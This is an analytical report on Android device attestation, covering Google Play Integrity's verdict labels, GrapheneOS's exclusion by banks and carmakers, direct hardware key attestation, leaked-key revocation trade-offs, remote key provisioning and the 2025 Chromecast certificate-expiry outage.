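The change also caused a failure unrelated to the state of the phone. Companies often set up work phones by scanning a QR code, by tapping an NFC tag (a small wireless chip), or through Android's "zero-touch" enrolment, which configures a phone when someone first switches it on. Setup installs a management app that the employer uses to enforce its rules.

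After the switch, Google's systems did not always recognise that these management apps came from Google Play. According to Android Enterprise Community's *Google Play Integrity API behavioral changes*, a notice on Google's forum for business customers, the affected apps would no longer receive integrity verdicts. An employer could therefore lose this information about phones it had bought and configured itself. Google fixed this by treating verified management apps as installed by Google Play, regardless of how the employer had enrolled the phone. The notice does not give the number of affected phones or the date of the fix.

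Google's two accounts of the rule differ. According to its developer documentation, an app from outside Google Play still gets the device label and loses only the optional parts of the verdict, while the notice describes a complete loss of verdicts. On either account, a management app that required the strong label would have stopped getting it.

TYC (2025), in *Issues with Google Play’s device integrity checks*, a thread on the same forum, reported another problem in the week of the switch. Phones managed through Intune were failing the strong check on 21 May. Another administrator replied that Workspace ONE, a competing management product, was also having trouble with Play Integrity, and a later reply said that the problem had been resolved on 22 May. The timing suggests a link to the switch, but nobody in the thread established the cause.

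### The labels in 2026

Google does not appear to have redefined the labels again in 2026. Its overview in late September 2026 listed the same three, and the strong label still required a recent update only on Android 13 and later. But Google says "this condition might change in the future."

A phone's label can also change while the label's definition stays the same. Google adjusts verdicts for particular devices when it sees excessive activity or evidence of a compromised key, and it sometimes issues temporary verdicts when hardware-backed evidence is unavailable. It tells developers to plan for outages and revoked keys. Developers can detect a shift most reliably by recording verdicts over time, which Google recommends doing before enforcing anything.

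### The 80% claim

Google's main evidence that Play Integrity works is a comparison between apps. In December 2024, Elliott wrote that apps using its features had 80% less unauthorised usage on average than other apps. The Google manager at the May 2025 conference said "over 80%", and *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* (Elliott and Lynch, 2025) gave 80% again that November. Since Google was already quoting the figure when it announced the stricter verdicts, the figure cannot measure their effect.

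None of these statements explains how Google made the comparison, and the two groups of apps probably differ in other ways. Suppose that apps with a dedicated anti-fraud team have 2% unauthorised usage and apps without one have 10%. If only the first group adopts Play Integrity, adopters will have 80% less unauthorised usage even if the service has no effect. However, developers with the worst abuse problems have the most reason to adopt Play Integrity, so the 80% figure could also understate the benefit.

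It is also unclear what Google counted. Elsewhere in their post, Elliott and Lynch use "unauthorized access" for the part of the verdict that shows whether a user installed or paid for the app on Google Play. If "unauthorized usage" means the same thing, the number mostly reflects pirated or redistributed copies of apps and has little to do with how accurately Google grades phones. The number also leaves out the harm to legitimate users whom an app turned away.

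A developer could run a much better test by enforcing the verdicts for a randomly chosen half of users, then comparing abuse in the two halves and counting how many genuine customers it had blocked. Elliott and Lynch already advise developers to collect verdicts without acting on them, and then to introduce enforcement gradually. Neither of Google's posts reports a test of this kind.

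## GrapheneOS: a secured phone system that fails the check

GrapheneOS is a phone operating system that an independent project builds from Android's open-source code, with added defences against attackers and more privacy for the user. A phone that runs it normally has a locked bootloader and checks the operating system's signature every time it starts. The phone still does not get Play Integrity's device label, so some banking apps and at least one carmaker's app have shut GrapheneOS users out. Phones that last received a security fix years ago can get the label. The project calls this anti-competitive. Google's position in its documentation is that it can vouch only for phones it has certified.

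### Why the phone fails

Suppose a bank's customer buys a Google Pixel, the only brand that GrapheneOS officially supported in late 2026. She unlocks the bootloader, replaces Google's version of Android with GrapheneOS, and locks the bootloader again. The phone will then start only an operating system that GrapheneOS's developers have signed. This mechanism, called verified boot, also protects Google's version of Android, which uses a different signing key.

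The customer's phone has the locked bootloader that the device label requires, but not the certified manufacturer's version of Android. Certification is tied to a licence for Google Mobile Services, the bundle of Google apps that includes the Play Store, and GrapheneOS doesn't have that licence. Its users can still install Google Play. *Graphene OS*, a review on the Linux news site LWN, explains that Google Play runs there as an ordinary app, without the special privileges it has on other Android phones.

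Someone from the project pointed out in a comment on LWN that better software would not solve the problem, because Google signs the verdicts. According to It's FOSS, another Linux news site, GrapheneOS does not try to fake certification because a fake would be fragile and need constant repair. The phone should still be able to earn the basic label, but rooted phones can earn it too. A bank that wants to accept GrapheneOS and reject rooted phones therefore has no suitable label to require.

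### Old phones that pass

The device label does not require recent security updates on any version of Android. Horne (2026), in *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut*, reported the project's complaint that Revolut, a financial app, had again locked out some GrapheneOS users while still supporting Android 9, which dates from 2018. The project also claims that phones that have gone ten years without a security fix can pass Google's checks. Clubic's *Google et Apple vont décider qui accède à internet* repeats this claim, which fits Google's published rules, but does not describe anyone testing such a phone.

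Some certified phones also shipped with broken hardware attestation, even though certification required it to work. GrapheneOS says in a guide for app developers that Play Integrity passes these phones anyway.

Whether any of these verdicts is an error depends on what the relying party wanted to know:

| What the relying party wants to know | Up-to-date GrapheneOS phone without the device label | Certified, untampered phone with old patches and the device label |
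|---|---|---|
| Does the phone run a manufacturer's Android that Google certified? | Correct rejection | Correct acceptance |
| Is the operating system just as its developer signed it? | False rejection | Correct acceptance |
| Does the phone have recent security fixes? | False rejection | False acceptance |

Google defines the label in terms of certification, so by that definition it made no mistake in either case. Elliott and Lynch likewise describe Play Integrity as a check that a request comes from an unmodified app, installed by Google Play, on a certified Android device.

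But relying parties often cite security as their reason for rejecting a phone, as Revolut did, according to GrapheneOS. If a bank wants to keep out phones with known security holes, relying on the device label leads to the wrong decision for both phones in the table. The label's name probably adds to the confusion, because "meets device integrity" sounds like a finding that nobody has tampered with the phone rather than a statement about licensing.

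### GrapheneOS's case

Android Authority's *GrapheneOS says Google is making life harder for rival operating systems* reports a May 2026 thread in which the project argued that Google's Play Integrity and Apple's equivalent, App Attest, exist to stop people from using hardware and software that the two companies have not approved. GrapheneOS wrote that "this will increasingly lock out hardware and OS competition". It also objected to changes in reCAPTCHA, the Google test that many websites use to tell people from bots. In some cases users may have to scan a QR code with an iPhone or a certified Android phone, so someone browsing on a Linux computer could need an approved phone to open a web page.

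In the thread, the GrapheneOS project called its system "far more secure than anything they permit." That is its opinion of its own product, but its complaint about inconsistent standards doesn't depend on that opinion. A rule meant to enforce security should not admit a phone with years of unfixed flaws while rejecting a locked phone with current fixes.

In December 2026, Punto Informatico reported a further complaint from GrapheneOS, this time about contactless payments with Google Wallet. Google is both the verifier and the relying party for these payments, and it requires a certified phone. GrapheneOS called this a sham security check and alleged that apps using Play Integrity breach the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that limits how the largest technology companies may treat competitors. The project also listed payment apps that work on its system in some countries, including Klarna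 in the EU and PayPal in Germany. If the list is right, contactless payment doesn't technically require Google's certification, although those companies may be accepting more risk. Some users reported that another app on the list, Curve Pay, had stopped working.

### Google's case

Google has said much less about the dispute. It had not publicly responded when Android Authority covered the May thread, so its case has to come mainly from its documentation. Google writes there that it "cannot provide any security, privacy, or app compatibility assurances" for an uncertified device. A bank that sees the device label knows its app is running on software that has passed Google's compatibility tests.

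This has some value to a bank because apps sometimes misbehave on GrapheneOS. ilSoftware.it, an Italian technology site, explains that some apps contain memory errors or badly designed tamper checks, and that GrapheneOS has a compatibility setting that relaxes some of its protections for them. A bank with few GrapheneOS customers may not want to support them.

Google also lets developers decide whether to use Play Integrity and which label to require. Its guide *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* explains how to check a phone's hardware evidence without a Play Integrity verdict. By this reasoning, someone whose bank rejects GrapheneOS should complain to the bank.

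Both arguments have limits. Google cannot vouch for software it hasn't tested, but it also decides which software is eligible for testing. In July 2024, Android Authority (2024) reported that some people at Google were open to a certification programme for alternative versions of Android, but that too few people used them to make it worthwhile. That is an understandable commercial reason, but it has nothing to do with whether GrapheneOS is safe. Developers are free to choose, but Google shows them only the device label by default, so a developer who never thought about GrapheneOS may exclude it without deciding to.

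### Reading the hardware evidence directly

GrapheneOS wants app developers to check the phone's hardware attestation themselves. In remote attestation terms, a bank that did this would be its own verifier. The check requires key attestation, which arrived with Android 7.0, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation*, and has been mandatory on phones that launched with Android 8 or later.

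The bank's server sends the app a nonce, and the app asks the phone's protected hardware to create a new key. The hardware returns the key with a chain of certificates, which includes a signed record of how the phone started. The server then works through these checks:

1. It follows the chain of certificates up to Google's root certificate, and makes sure that Google has not revoked any key in the chain.
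2. It confirms that the record comes from protected hardware and contains the nonce.
3. It confirms from the app's identifier and signing key that the request comes from the bank's genuine app.
4. It reads a field called verifiedBootState. "Verified" means that the phone trusts the operating system's signature because of a key the manufacturer built in. "SelfSigned" means that the phone's owner installed the key.
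5. If the state is "SelfSigned", it looks up the key's fingerprint in the bank's list of accepted keys.

The server can also require a minimum patch level, because the hardware signs that too. Even an attacker who takes over the operating system after startup cannot easily change that level. The server has to check that the record is in the right place in the chain, which is easy to get wrong. Otherwise, an attacker could add certificates to the end and fake an attestation.

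GrapheneOS publishes the fingerprints that the bank needs in a signed file. The file has a timestamp so that a server can detect if an attacker substitutes an older list. It contains 21 fingerprints, one for each supported model from the Pixel 6 to the Pixel 10a. The project includes only models that still receive security updates for their kernel, drivers and firmware.

Each fingerprint identifies who signed the operating system for that model, not which release the phone is running. The bank therefore doesn't need a new entry for each GrapheneOS update, which avoids most of the upkeep of a list of raw hashes. The bank does have to trust GrapheneOS not to sign a bad release, but it already places the same trust in every phone manufacturer whose system it accepts.

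A bank that checks hardware evidence itself can also reject a certified phone with old patches, which it cannot do using Google's device label. It can keep checking phones when Google's verdict service is down if it has a recent copy of Google's revocation list.

The arrangement still depends on Google, because the certificate chain ends at Google's root certificate and Google decides which keys to revoke. GrapheneOS acknowledges that someone with a leaked attestation key could fake a phone's evidence. It suggests "pinning", in which the server stores a key from a particular phone and uses it at later checks to verify that the same hardware is responding. This helps once a genuine phone has enrolled, but the bank still has to rely on the certificate chain for the first check.

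To accommodate phones with broken hardware attestation, GrapheneOS suggests that developers could accept any phone that passes either the direct check or Play Integrity. This would admit phones running GrapheneOS without turning away existing customers. It would also still admit certified phones with old patches, so it would fix the false rejections in the table but not the false acceptances.

The main drawback is the work for the bank, which has to write and maintain the checks, update its list when GrapheneOS supports new phones, and decide whether it trusts the project. If the developers of five other operating systems ask for the same treatment, the bank has five more decisions to make. It could easily leave out a small system, as Sadeghi and Stüble feared, even without Google's involvement. The GrapheneOS project seems to recognise the problem. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports the project's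 view that asking each app individually for permission is not the right solution.

### Who accepts GrapheneOS

ilSoftware.it reports that, by the GrapheneOS project's count, about 12 banking apps from six to eight companies have made changes specifically to allow the system. Some companies removed or altered checks that had been blocking it, while others added direct hardware attestation alongside Play Integrity. GrapheneOS has not published which method each app uses, so the number that follow its guide is unknown and presumably smaller than 12.

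Far more apps work on GrapheneOS without any special arrangement. The project estimates that about 90% of banking apps run on it, and partly credits its own compatibility work. Volunteers maintain a database of user reports from many countries. But an app that works today may stop working if its developer starts to enforce the device label. Android Authority reported in 2024 that Authy, an app for login codes, kept using Play Integrity despite the project's objections.

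GrapheneOS also says that Hyundai and Kia officially added support for it to their car apps in 2026, using hardware attestation to recognise phones that run it. CyberInsider reported this in June but quoted neither carmaker, so the account of how they did it comes only from GrapheneOS.

That report arose from a dispute with Volkswagen, whose app had stopped letting GrapheneOS users sign in. GrapheneOS asked them to leave one-star reviews and seek compensation for features they had lost after buying their cars. *Volkswagen blocks custom Android ROM users from VW application* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes a July report by the German technology news site heise online that the lockout also affected LineageOS and /e/OS, two other alternative versions of Android. Drivers could no longer use their phones to check their car's remaining range, book a service appointment, or control charging and air conditioning.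 According to heise, Volkswagen had changed its servers to admit only phones with Google's Play services pre-installed. The company said it was looking into the matter, but that affected users should not expect to regain access soon.

Volkswagen's rule is inconsistent in the same way as Revolut's. *Почему эксперты считают запрет GrapheneOS спорным шагом* (2026), an article on the small Russian motoring site 110km.ru, says that Volkswagen cited its security requirements as the reason for the exclusion while still listing Android 10, from 2019, as supported. The harm to users is easier to see here than with a bank. They had bought cars with features that depended on the app, and they lost those features because of a change on Volkswagen's servers, although nothing in the car or the phone had changed.

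### UnifiedAttestation, a rival with a different owner

In March 2026, several European companies announced UnifiedAttestation, an open-source alternative to Play Integrity. Android Authority's *No banking apps on your custom ROM?* names Volla, a phone maker, as its main backer, with Murena, the company behind /e/OS, and the team behind iodéOS as partners. Volla said developers could add UnifiedAttestation to an app with "just a few lines of code". The app would then receive signed attestation data without using Google's servers.

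The members of the consortium would check and certify one another's operating systems and phone models. The companies plan to release the code under a permissive licence, so anyone could read it, but the members would still decide which phones pass. They sell phones and systems that need approval, so each has some reason to be lenient with a partner and strict with an outside competitor.

GrapheneOS rejected the plan and called on developers of privacy-focused apps to boycott it. It argued that Play Integrity "should be regulated out of existence" and that phone makers should not set up another system that permits their own products and excludes others. It believes this should be illegal for Volla and Murena as well as for Google.

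The objection is fair, but Google controls the main app store for Android, while Volla and Murena have no comparable power over app developers. A developer could also accept UnifiedAttestation alongside Play Integrity, which would let the app work on more phones. But many apps might come to require approval from one of the two groups. A system that neither had certified would then be no better off, and developers might feel they had already dealt with the problem of alternative systems.

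According to the German hardware site Hardwareluxx, GrapheneOS proposed an alternative in which banks and public bodies would write down specific technical security standards, and independent certifiers would approve any device that met them, including those from small projects. This is close to the original idea of property attestation. It would separate the party that defines "secure" from the companies whose products have to pass. Somebody would also have to agree on the standards, pay for the tests and repeat them as the software changed. The advantage of Play Integrity for a bank is that Google already does all of this in its own way.

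### Germany's identity wallet

Rejection matters more when the relying party is a public body, because someone whose bank rejects GrapheneOS may be able to find another bank but can't choose a different state to issue their identity document. Germany is developing a digital wallet for carrying official proof of identity on a phone. *Establishing app integrity*, part of the wallet's published development documentation, tells developers to require the strong label on Android 13 and later and the device label on Android 9 to 12.

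Under these rules, a fully updated phone running GrapheneOS fails. A certified phone on Android 9 with no recent security fixes passes, but a certified phone on Android 14 fails if it has not been updated for more than a year. These results are hard to explain as a single security standard.

The strictness on newer phones may be partly unintended. The documentation says that the strong label provides hardware-backed proof that the phone booted soundly. Since May 2025, the device label has also provided that proof on these phones. The documentation does not mention the strong label's newer requirement for recent updates. The developers may well want phones with recent fixes, but the reason they give justifies requiring only the device label.

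The wallet's design avoids some other exclusions. It omits the optional part of the verdict that reports on other apps, because users can switch off the underlying Google service and because rejecting people who use screen readers could conflict with accessibility law. For privacy, the design has the wallet's server use classic requests and decrypt the verdicts with its own stored keys, so that it does not have to send each one back to Google. The phone still needs Google Play services to obtain a verdict, and a national identity wallet would presumably also need Google to raise the daily limit of 10,000 requests per app.

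The documentation mentions at the end of its Android instructions that key attestation can also prove a sound boot and could support systems without Google Play services. So the developers knew of a way to admit GrapheneOS but did not make it part of the required checks. In its May 2026 thread, GrapheneOS accused governments in general of "directly participating in locking out competition via their own services". The German documentation shows no such intent, but a wallet built to its rules would lock out competition.

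### Complaints without a ruling on Play Integrity

In 2024, GrapheneOS threatened to sue Google and its partners unless Google allowed the system through Play Integrity. In November 2026, it was still asking supporters for introductions to prosecutors and regulators. Clubic's *GrapheneOS accuse Google de menacer les fabricants de smartphones* recounts a more serious allegation the project was making by then, that Google had repeatedly questioned phone makers about their links with GrapheneOS and had then used the terms of their Google Mobile Services licences to discourage them from working with it.

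The project also accused Google of breaking US criminal law and said it wanted to speak to the Department of Justice. These allegations come from the project's own posts, and Google had not yet answered TechRadar's request for comment when *GrapheneOS blasts Google for ‘anti-competitive behavior’* was published. At least one manufacturer was working with GrapheneOS despite any pressure. Cybernews' *Google is waging war against us, GrapheneOS says, mentions prison time* reports that the project confirmed in September that a Motorola phone would run its system.

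No regulator or court appears to have decided whether Play Integrity breaks competition law. The closest ruling concerns Google's contracts with phone makers. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google more than €4 billion for abusing its dominant position in Android, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the fine on 2 July 2026 at €4.125 billion. The practices at issue included "anti-fragmentation" agreements, which required manufacturers that wanted to license certain Google apps to promise not to sell phones with versions of Android that Google had not approved.

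The alleged pressure on phone makers, if it occurred, would closely resemble those agreements. The complaint about Play Integrity fits that ruling less well, because Google offers the service to app developers, who are free not to use it. A regulator would have to consider how free developers are in practice to go without it, and whether Google could protect apps just as well while accepting GrapheneOS's keys.

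The Digital Markets Act might be a more direct route, since it allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. But the Android measures the Commission proposed in April 2026 address a different problem. They would give competing AI services better access to apps on Android phones, according to AFP's *EU tells Google to open Android to AI rivals* (2026).

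## How devices that should fail obtained passing verdicts

GrapheneOS wants app developers to change their rules to accept its phones. Other people whose phones failed Google's checks found ways to get a passing verdict. At first they imitated the responses of a phone that would pass. Once Google required signatures from protected hardware, imitation no longer worked, and leaked attestation keys became the main weakness. Google can revoke a leaked key, but tens of thousands of legitimate phones may depend on the same key.

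### Who wanted a passing verdict

Researchers seem to have written very little about the people who bypass these checks, so the best evidence of their motives is what apps use the verdicts for.

Some people who seek a passing verdict for a device that should fail just want to keep using a phone they have modified. For example, a woman might replace the operating system on an old phone because its maker has stopped updating it, then find that her banking app won't open. She wants to get past the check only so that she can pay her rent.

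Game cheaters, by contrast, want full control of a phone that still appears unmodified. Mousavi and colleagues explain that an attacker can change how an app behaves by editing the app itself, or by gaining root access to the phone and injecting code. Games such as Ingress check phones partly to catch this.

Fraud operations need passing verdicts in bulk. Someone who opens 500 accounts to collect sign-up bonuses has to make them look like 500 customers with ordinary phones, preferably without buying that many phones.

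Each new use of a verdict can add another motive to get a passing one for a device that should fail. *Vronicle* (Liu, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that relies on SafetyNet to show that a video came from an untampered camera app. A false acceptance there could help someone present a fabricated video as real footage.

The bank would probably lose nothing by accepting the woman's phone. But if she fakes a passing verdict, the bank can't tell her apart from a thief, because it would receive the same verdict from both.

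### How one solution reached many phones

Working out how to satisfy a check is hard, but most users can copy the solution without any special skill. If a volunteer spends 400 hours on the problem and 50,000 people use the result, the work comes to less than half a minute per user. Other volunteers can test the solution on phone models that the first one doesn't own, and repair it after Google changes the checks.

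Criminals can use the published work too, so even a vendor that cares only about security has a reason to avoid false rejections. Every harmless phone that fails gives its owner a reason to help defeat the verdict service, and some of those owners will be good programmers. If their phones had a legitimate way to pass, some of them would probably stop working on bypasses.

Publishing a bypass method also helps Google, which can read the same forums and adapt its checks. Fraud operations therefore have good reason to keep their methods private, and the best-known methods may not be the most damaging.

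### Imitated answers

SafetyNet's early checks ran mostly in the phone's ordinary software, so someone with root access controlled what the checks could detect. Liu and colleagues give this as the reason people could bypass the early service.

Google could break existing imitations by updating the checks, but volunteers then revised the imitations to work again. Neither side could gain a permanent advantage while the checks ran on machines controlled by the people trying to evade them.

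Hardware attestation changed this, because an owner can't edit the signed record of how the phone started without invalidating the signature. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the tool used to defeat the older checks could not defeat the hardware-backed ones, though they still listed attacks on the operating system's kernel as a weakness.

Google still had to accept weaker evidence from older phones, so a modified device could improve its chances of passing by imitating one. The May 2025 hardware requirement limited this tactic. Google's temporary verdicts, which keep legitimate phones working when hardware evidence is unavailable, presumably give modified devices another way to pass.

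In a small laboratory test described in *Assessing the Security Coverage of the Google Play Integrity API on Android*, Vargas, Gaspar and colleagues found that a rooted phone received no integrity labels. The result is based on three requests, and the phone ran Android 10, so the test doesn't cover the stricter rules for newer versions.

They also ran a modified app on unrooted phones and used a tool that alters a program as it runs. The phones correctly kept their device labels, since nobody had tampered with their operating systems. However, someone who cheats by interfering only with a game may not need a false device verdict. According to the paper's results table, Google marked the modified app as unrecognised, but the text describes it as recognised.

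### Leaked keys

A valid signature proves only that the signer had the key. *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (Barnes and Willden, 2019) lists accidental disclosure, mishandling and suspected extraction by an attacker as reasons Google might have to revoke a key.

The original way of installing keys made leaks more likely. Google sent secret attestation keys to phone manufacturers, who loaded them into phones on the production line, so a key could leak before it reached a phone. Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026) acknowledges that this created a risk of manufacturers mismanaging the keys.

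Anyone with a copy of such a key can sign a record for a phone that does not exist, stating that its bootloader is locked and it has the latest security fixes. The verifier will find a valid signature, a fresh nonce and a certificate chain that leads to Google. With software checks, an imitator had to fool many tests, and Google could add more. Hardware attestation is much harder to defeat on any one phone, but it makes the verdict depend heavily on a few keys staying secret.

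Google publishes an online list of keys that verifiers should no longer trust. Barnes and Willden explain that each entry marks a key as permanently revoked or temporarily suspended and gives a reason, such as a compromised key or a software flaw.

### Revoking a key that 100,000 phones share

Manufacturers put the same key in many phones to protect privacy. If every phone signed with its own permanent key, any two apps could compare signatures and tell they were on the same phone.

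Android's older compatibility rules, in the Android Open Source Project's *Keys and Credentials*, required manufacturers to share each key across enough devices that it could not be used to identify an individual device. One way to comply was to use the same key for all phones of a model until at least 100,000 had been made, after which the manufacturer could use a different key for each 100,000. The rules set no maximum, so a manufacturer that made a million phones of one model could use ten keys or just one.

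The revision notes in the Android Open Source Project's *Android 15* (2024) show that that suggestion was removed from the rules in September 2024. The project's rules for Android 17 require only that manufacturers prevent attestation keys "from being used as permanent device identifiers". Changing the rules did not replace the keys in phones that people already owned.

Suppose that a key shared by a batch of 100,000 phones leaks. If Google revokes it, up to 100,000 sound phones may start to fail. If Google leaves it valid, any number of unsound devices can use it to pass. Google can't use the signatures to tell the two groups apart, because the phones were given a shared key to make them indistinguishable.

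A simple calculation shows when revocation is worthwhile. Let $N$ be the number of sound phones that share the key, $r$ the cost of wrongly rejecting one of them, and $a$ the cost of wrongly accepting an unsound device. Revocation does less harm than inaction once the number of unsound devices using the key exceeds

$$u^* = \frac{N \times r}{a}.$$

If a bank loses £5 on average for each sound phone it rejects and £250 for each unsound one it accepts, then for a batch of 100,000

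$$u^* = \frac{100{,}000 \times 5}{250} = 2{,}000.$$

The bank would do better to put up with the first 2,000 impostors. The table repeats the calculation for other batch sizes:

| Phones sharing the key | What the key reveals about a phone | Unsound devices before revocation pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exactly which phone it is | The first one |
| 1,000 | That it is one of 1,000 | More than 20 |
| 100,000 | That it is one of 100,000 | More than 2,000 |
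| 1,000,000 | That it is one of a million | More than 20,000 |

Larger batches give owners more privacy, but they also make it more expensive to act on a leak.

Relying parties would also disagree about when to revoke a key. If a game loses £20 for each paying player it turns away and £2 for each cheat it admits, its threshold for the same batch is a million devices. The bank would want Google to revoke the key long before the game did, but Google keeps one list for both. Most of the harm from a revocation falls on phone owners, who did nothing wrong and cannot replace a factory-installed key.

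Barnes and Willden wrote in 2019 that Google must revoke affected keys immediately. Bires (2022) noted in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, a post on Google's developer blog, that revocation could have a large impact on consumers because more and more services relied on attestation.

Google could make revoking a key less disruptive by suspending the key while it investigates, or by giving the affected phones temporary verdicts based on other evidence. But that evidence may be easier to imitate, which is the problem hardware keys were supposed to solve. A bank that had pinned its customers' phones, as GrapheneOS advises, could still recognise them after the revocation, but would have to decide how to handle new customers.

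### Certificates that expire in two weeks

Google's longer-term answer is remote key provisioning. Google made it optional with Android 12 and said that it would be mandatory with Android 13. It works as follows:

1. The phone's protected hardware creates a permanent key pair. At the factory, the manufacturer reads out only the public half and registers it with Google.
2. When the owner first connects the phone to the internet, the protected hardware creates a supply of attestation keys. It signs a request for certificates with the permanent key.
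3. Google's server checks that the request comes from a registered phone and returns certificates for the new keys.
4. The phone uses a different attestation key for each app, and requests more certificates when the old ones expire or the supply runs low.

The secret keys never leave the phone, so a factory cannot leak them. Bires wrote in 2022 that certificates would generally last up to two months. Google says that phones were changing their keys every 14 days by August 2026.

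If somebody extracts the keys from one of these phones, Google can refuse to issue that phone any more certificates. The stolen keys then stop working within 14 days, or after about seven days on average if Google acts at a random point in the cycle. The other 99,999 phones in the old batch are unaffected. The refusal works even if a bank never checks the revocation list, provided the bank rejects expired certificates.

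A fraud operation can no longer use one leaked factory key for all its devices indefinitely. It has to compromise a phone, then compromise another when Google blocks the first.

Flaws that affect a whole model are harder to deal with. Bires says that Google can stop issuing certificates to devices with software it knows is compromised. This is better than permanent revocation because the devices can recover once the flaw is fixed. But if two million phones have the flaw, all of them may fail the check until they receive an update, and some manufacturers will have stopped providing updates by then.

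### What remote provisioning costs

Apps now learn less about a phone, because two apps on the same phone no longer see the same key. But Google now receives regular requests signed with a key unique to the phone. To limit what it can learn, Google has split the system so that the server that checks a phone's identity does not see the attestation keys it is certifying. Google also says it keeps no lasting record of what it signs and that outside auditors review the service. Owners still have to trust Google to run the system as it describes.

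This protection makes enforcement harder. If Google finds that a fraud operation is using an attestation key, it should be unable to trace the key to the phone that requested it. It could reject that key, but the phone could request another. Google would need some other sign of which phone to cut off, such as known flaws in its software or an unusual number of requests. Neither Bires nor Google's 2026 paper explains how Google identifies an individual compromised phone.

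Phones also need an internet connection to renew their certificates. This matters little for Play Integrity, which needs a connection anyway, but it could matter to an organisation that checks hardware evidence on a closed network. A phone that spends three weeks offline on a ship could run out of valid certificates before it returns.

Shorter certificate lifetimes also make an outage worse. If phones renewed only at the last moment, with renewals spread evenly over time, a two-day failure of Google's server would leave about 14% of phones (2/14) without a valid 14-day certificate by the end. With 60-day certificates, it would be about 3%. Phones that renew early would avoid most of this, but a shorter lifetime still gives a sound phone less time to work without Google's server, even as it lets Google shut out a compromised phone sooner.

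Relying parties that check the evidence themselves also had to adapt. Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?* explains that since 10 April 2026, phones with remote provisioning have used only a new root certificate. A bank that had not added that certificate to its trusted list would presumably have started rejecting these phones, even though they were sound.

Older phones still use factory keys, and the Android Open Source Project's code allows for phones that support both factory keys and the newer kind. As long as verifiers accept factory keys, anyone who can present a device as an older model can still use a leaked one.

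### How common bypassing is

No reliable measurement of bypassing seems to be public. Bypasses are hard to measure mainly because a successful one looks like a sound phone in the verifier's records. If 97% of the phones that use an app pass, it could be that 3% are unsound and all of them fail, or that 30% are unsound and nine out of ten of those pass.

The closest thing to an official figure for bypassing is Google's estimate that device labels would fall by about 0.4% when it required hardware evidence in May 2025. Some phones that lost the label may have been imitating sound ones, but others may have been sound phones with faulty attestation. Phones that passed with leaked keys would have kept the label. The estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on bypassing.

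Google's revocation list doesn't settle the question either. It lists keys, not the devices that misused them, and Google revoked some of those keys for other reasons.

Google could probably produce a better estimate for factory keys. If a manufacturer put a key in 100,000 phones and Google saw signs of 400,000 devices using it, at least 300,000 of them would be impostors. Google says it adjusts verdicts when it sees excessive activity, so it evidently looks for something of this kind, but it does not appear to have published any counts. An independent researcher could instead recruit owners of modified phones and record how many of the phones pass, although volunteers would be a poor sample of fraud operations.

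## When a verdict service fails or is withdrawn

Bypasses let unsound devices pass, but a fault on the vendor's side can make sound devices fail, and on a much larger scale. Every sound device of some model may fail on the same day, or many apps may stop receiving verdicts at once. Vendors also close verdict services on purpose, and developers then have to replace the check or do without it.

### The Chromecasts that became untrusted

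On 9 March 2025, owners of two old Google streaming devices, the second-generation Chromecast and Chromecast Audio, could no longer play anything on them. The devices play films or music that the owner sends from a phone app, the first through a television and the second through speakers. 9to5Google's *[Fixed] Chromecast (2nd gen) and Audio can’t Cast in ‘Untrusted’ outage* reports that apps such as YouTube warned of an "untrusted device" and suggested that outdated firmware might be to blame. Owners could only close the message. The Chromecasts otherwise seemed to work, and still showed photos and the weather when idle.

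The check that failed was device authentication, which is similar to a verdict service. Google's software on the phone checks that the Chromecast is genuine before letting an app use it. In remote attestation terms, the Chromecast is the attester, Google's software is the verifier and the app is the relying party. The check doesn't cover which firmware the Chromecast runs, and it doesn't need a fresh verdict from a Google server. But as with Play Integrity, the app's developer depends on a decision that Google's code makes.

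Google (2025) said on its support forum on 11 March that it had found the cause. It never said what the cause was, and Engadget's *Google apologizes for Chromecast outage and promises a fix* noted the lack of specifics. The best explanation comes from the Reddit user tchebb, reported in Android Authority's *Here's how you can fix Chromecast authentication errors before Google does* (2025). Each Chromecast proves that it is genuine with a chain of certificates, much as an Android phone does. A certificate in the middle of the chain had expired after ten years, so Google's apps rejected every device that relied on it. Tchebb's first-generation Chromecast kept working because its equivalent certificate was valid for 20 years.

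Tchebb also found that the certificate-checking code in Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, seems to have ignored expiry dates until 2016. Whoever issued the ten-year certificate probably didn't expect the date to matter. Checking dates is good practice, but adding the check gave devices already in people's homes a deadline that nobody seems to have written down.

CyberInsider's *Google rolls out fix for bricked Chromecast devices but there's a catch* gives a slightly different account, in which the Chromecasts used the certificate to authenticate with Google's servers. Tchebb's account fits the evidence better, because some owners set up their devices by turning back the clock on their phone, which would have made no difference if a server had been checking the date.

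The repair took between five and eleven days, depending on what the owner had done in the meantime:

| March 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 | Apps start rejecting the devices. |
| 10 | Google acknowledges the problem and tells owners not to do a factory reset. |
| 11 | Google says it has found the cause. |
| 12 | Google emails owners, but has no fix or date to offer. |
| 13 | Google starts sending new firmware to devices that are online. |
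| 14 | Google expects the new firmware to reach everyone that day. |
| 17 | Google declares the disruption over for owners who did not reset, and starts releasing an app update for those who did. |
| 20 | Google expects the app update to reach everyone that day. |

According to a Reddit user who examined the new firmware, the only significant change was a replacement certificate for the same key, valid until 2045. Because the key stayed the same, its signatures on the certificates further down the chain were still good, so Google could give every device the same small file instead of issuing each one a new identity.

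Google could instead have changed the apps to accept the expired certificate. As Android Authority explains, that would have meant coordinating releases of Chrome, Google Play services and the Google Home app. Updating iPhone apps with Google's casting code built in might have taken even longer.

### Why resetting a Chromecast made things worse

Cluley (2025) points out in *Chromecast chaos* that people have learned to try a factory reset when a gadget malfunctions. One owner wrote on Google's forum that the Google Home app's help pages had recommended a reset.

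A Chromecast downloads new firmware over the owner's Wi-Fi. A factory reset erases the Wi-Fi settings, and the owner has to enter them again through Google Home. But Google Home ran the same authentication check during setup, so setup failed. A reset Chromecast therefore could not get online to download the new certificate it needed to pass the check. Owners who had reset their devices waited longest because Google had to update Google Home before they could complete setup.

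Owners who had left their Chromecasts alone fared better, because the devices could still download firmware while apps rejected them. To be able to repair mistakes like this, a vendor has to keep the update route separate from the check that might fail.

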